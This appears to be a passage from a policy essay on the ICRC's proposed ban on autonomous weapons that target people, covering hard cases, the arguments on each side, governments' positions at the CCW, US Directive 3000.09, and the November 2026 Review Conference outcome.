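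Leaving tanks out of the ban is defensible because a crew who want to surrender can climb out and move away from the object the weapon targets, although they are still in danger. A foot soldier can't do this because the weapon targets his body.

Russian assault troops have used motorbikes in Ukraine, so whether a weapon that targets motorbikes counts as targeting people is a practical question. Motorbikes don't move without riders, so a weapon that targets moving ones is in effect targeting people, even if the manufacturer describes the target profile as a light vehicle. A ban that could be avoided by changing a label would achieve very little. The companion rule would solve the problem, because a motorbike is not military by nature.

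A weapon that homes in on a mobile phone raises the same difficulty. The phone is an object, but somebody is usually carrying it, and an army that attacks it is normally trying to kill its owner. The word "represents" in the ICRC's text seems broad enough to cover such a weapon. A treaty would still have to explain when an object represents the person carrying it, or states would interpret the word to suit the weapons they already had.

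The wording on target profiles covers the sentry gun because the gun searches for a human figure, though its maker might argue that the intruder's disobedience triggers it, not the intruder's presence. It is harder to decide whether a treaty should ban the gun. Its warning gives an intruder a chance to obey, which a mine doesn't, and a fenced border zone without residents is about the most favourable place for such a weapon. But the intruder may be deaf, injured, too frightened to move or unable to understand the language.

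Requiring an operator's order hinders the army little against a lone intruder but more in a mass attack, and an absolute ban has no exception for mass attacks. Under the ban, the army could still use the gun if an operator ordered each shot.

If a drone's software detects people only so that it can hold fire, people are not part of its target profile. Banning such a drone would be a mistake because it would discourage a safeguard. But reversing one rule in the software could make the drone attack the people it used to avoid. Paragraph 25 depends on what a system is capable of, while the ICRC's ban depends on its design or use. Under the ICRC's ban, a state could therefore lawfully own thousands of these drones and convert them in a crisis. Inspectors would need access to the software to detect this, and armies are unlikely to grant it.

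When an operator marks a man and the drone follows a stored image of him, the wording on target profiles would seem to apply. But the exclusion in paragraph 25 should take the attack outside the ban, because the operator chose this particular man. This exclusion works well for a drone that can only attack people an operator has marked. If the drone can also find people by itself, its design would probably bring it under the ban even on days when operators mark every target.

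A supporter of the ban may welcome that result, because nobody could check afterwards which mode the army had used. An army that wants to buy one model for both purposes will object. The paragraph would be clearer if it said it does not apply when an operator has selected the person and can still see them. Without this, opponents can claim that the paragraph threatens ordinary guided weapons.

### A simple rule or a judgement about each attack

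Supporters say people can apply a rule about target profiles before anyone dies. An engineer and the official who buys the software both know whether it searches for human beings. Judging each attack separately requires a commander to predict everyone the weapon might encounter, and investigators to work out later what the commander knew, perhaps after the weapon has destroyed its own records.

The motorbike and the drone with two modes are hard to classify under the proposed rule, but the rule can still settle most cases. For example, an order to strike any armed person in a square kilometre would plainly violate it.

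Opponents reply that existing law already covers the harmful conduct. For example, a commander who sends a drone into a town knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from fighters is already breaking the law. They argue that the ban would therefore newly forbid only attacks that are lawful today.

This is correct, but it applies to every preventive rule. A speed limit forbids some journeys that would have harmed nobody, and the mine ban prohibited some carefully fenced minefields. The case for a ban depends on whether the unlawful attacks it prevents matter more than the lawful ones it rules out. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reported that Pakistan made a related point in March 2026. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard can respond to the challenges of this century, rather than whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law.

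A more damaging objection is that the category depends on the type of target rather than the risk to civilians. The ICRC's ban would cover a drone that attacks uniformed soldiers in a trench system with no civilians nearby, but not one that attacks trucks on a road full of refugees, even though the second is likely to kill many more civilians. The ICRC can answer that its companion rule would prohibit the attacks on the trucks. The two rules together reflect the risk much better than the ban alone, so a government that accepted only the ban would leave this objection largely unanswered.

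Lundgren and Wood object to including human targets in the basic definition of an autonomous weapon, because that would prejudice later debate. The ICRC's text avoids this problem because it specifies human targets only for one rule.

Opponents also fear that a ban would rule out weapons that might spare civilians. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly recognised that emerging technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances", although it also mentioned the danger of proliferation to armed groups. No published trial has shown a machine choosing human targets more reliably than soldiers do, so the benefit is unproven. A ban today would also stop much of the development work that could show whether it is real.

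Supporters of a ban can respond that a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to allow the weapons. States could amend the treaty if later evidence favoured the weapons, but if they allow them and the evidence turns out badly, many armies and armed groups will already have them. That is a good reason for caution, though amending a treaty is slow and a state at war may not wait. A ban would also let armies keep using most of the technology that has improved accuracy so far, such as guidance for a drone whose pilot has marked the target.

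### What governments have said

Most governments have argued about binding rules in general and have said little about weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. In the same briefing, the organisation complains that states "have not addressed" anti-personnel systems in the expert group. A country's support for a binding instrument therefore does not show that it supports the ICRC's paragraph.

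Russia rejects any new prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automated United Nations transcript, its delegate said he saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions. He claimed, without giving evidence, that the weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. He also said that each state should decide for itself how people control them.

The United States has concentrated on the operator's conduct. In March it rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella reported. A good-faith standard depends on what the operator believed and how careful they were, whereas the ICRC's paragraph depends only on what the weapon looks for, so a careful operator would have no defence under it. In September the US delegation wanted more work on how existing law applies, and proposed that states voluntarily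 exchange information about their practice.

Türkiye went further and opposed a treaty in principle. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said on 4 September that the Group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one. She said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report should affect legitimate industrial activity. Türkiye has a commercial interest, since a Turkish company makes the Kargu-2, but that doesn't make its legal argument wrong.

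India's objection applies more directly to the idea of a forbidden category. Its ambassador said in September that states face different security realities and should avoid the "stigmatization of emerging technologies". A ban works partly through stigma, which makes companies and officials reluctant to be associated with the weapon. Campaigners see this stigma as one of the main benefits of a ban.

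Israel's delegate said little except that the agreed elements did not prejudge their legal nature and that Israel was ready to continue talking. A Reuters story, carried by The News International as *'Killer robots'* (2026), lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms-producing countries that opposed binding rules.

On the other side, Austria told the preparatory meeting it wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Mexico and New Zealand asked for both prohibitions and regulations. Brazil, working with Norway and Ireland, had delivered a joint statement for 47 states in favour of negotiations, and Algeria had delivered one for the African parties. None of these governments specified in their speeches at the meeting that the prohibitions should include targeting people. The ICRC did, calling it an outstanding issue that negotiators should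 resolve.

Singapore's delegate raised a difficulty for all the supporters, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it. The mine ban has had mixed results. The largest military powers never joined, yet the treaty led other states to destroy enormous stockpiles. But it did not stop Russia from using mines in Ukraine, and that use helped drive other countries to leave the treaty.

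### How US policy treats human targets

The Pentagon has treated people as a special kind of target since 2012, when it issued Directive 3000.09. The directive exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles from senior review, but only if they did not select humans as targets. It also exempted autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, but only against equipment.

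The 2023 version of the directive extends the exemption for supervised defence, which covers only "materiel targets", to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. The army can therefore skip the review for a gun that shoots down rockets fired at a base, but not if the same gun will fire by itself at soldiers climbing the fence. A crewed attack boat appears to count as materiel, so the directive, like the ICRC's wording, treats people differently from objects with people inside.

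A weapon that targets people can pass the review if it satisfies senior officials. They consider whether commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, whether the weapon will stay within the intended area and time, and whether its design reduces the risk of unintended attacks. They also need a legal review and a plan for realistic testing.

US officials have used the distinction between people and equipment in this policy for more than a decade, so it is harder for them to argue that the distinction is meaningless. But they can consistently hold that people are more difficult to target lawfully and that careful review is a better response than a ban. The exemptions may also exist partly because the navy already had supervised guns that shot down missiles when officials wrote the directive.

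The revision that the president ordered in June, due by 3 September, could strengthen, keep or remove the treatment of human targets. The Pentagon can make such a change without asking Congress or telling other governments, whereas a state has to give a year's notice to leave a CCW protocol.

### What the negotiators dropped

The chair's texts of May and December 2025 included part of what the ICRC wanted. According to the ICRC, they limited the targets of autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. A lawyer might have argued that this also excluded people, since a military objective by nature is normally an object. The ICRC asked for a separate ban on targeting people, so it evidently did not want to depend on that reading. The restriction had been dropped by the draft report of July 2026, whose substantive part reproduced the chair's text of 5 June.

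More provisions were removed in the final week. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September why he had deleted an entire, much-revised paragraph. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things.

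The report that the Group adopted the following night does not ban weapons that target people or limit targets to military objectives by nature. It affirms that humanitarian law applies, that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with it, and that people remain accountable. Norway, Ireland and Brazil listed other omissions at the United Nations preparatory meeting a few days later. The report no longer requires the weapons to be predictable and reliable, or their use to be traceable. It also no longer requires a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or target parameters, a rule that would have restricted learning during a mission.

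Austria said that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. This worked because the report needed consensus, so any of the 128 parties could block it. A provision that most parties supported could survive only if no party was willing to block the whole report over it.

### The decision in November

Before the Review Conference, supporters sought a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His proposal still referred to a "draft protocol", which would be legally binding on the states that joined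 it. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

The conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, forcing the cancellation of some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

The parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, the legal news service Jurist reported. The experts are to recommend one or the other when the two years are up. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

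The outcome neither accepts nor rejects the ICRC's paragraph, so supporters can propose it again. The postponement may help them slightly, because a government might tolerate a rule against targeting people in a non-binding document. But a non-binding rule would be a much weaker achievement than the mine ban. If the instrument is to be binding, Russia, the United States or any other party can still withhold its consent.

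One way around a veto is Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties request a conference to negotiate a new protocol. According to Stop Killer Robots, that would take 65 states, and the campaign counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one at the Review Conference. But Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore argue that they could still veto a protocol when it came up for adoption.

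The other way is to negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did over mines. Russia has called any move to another forum counterproductive, and even South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against splitting the discussion. A separate treaty could ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
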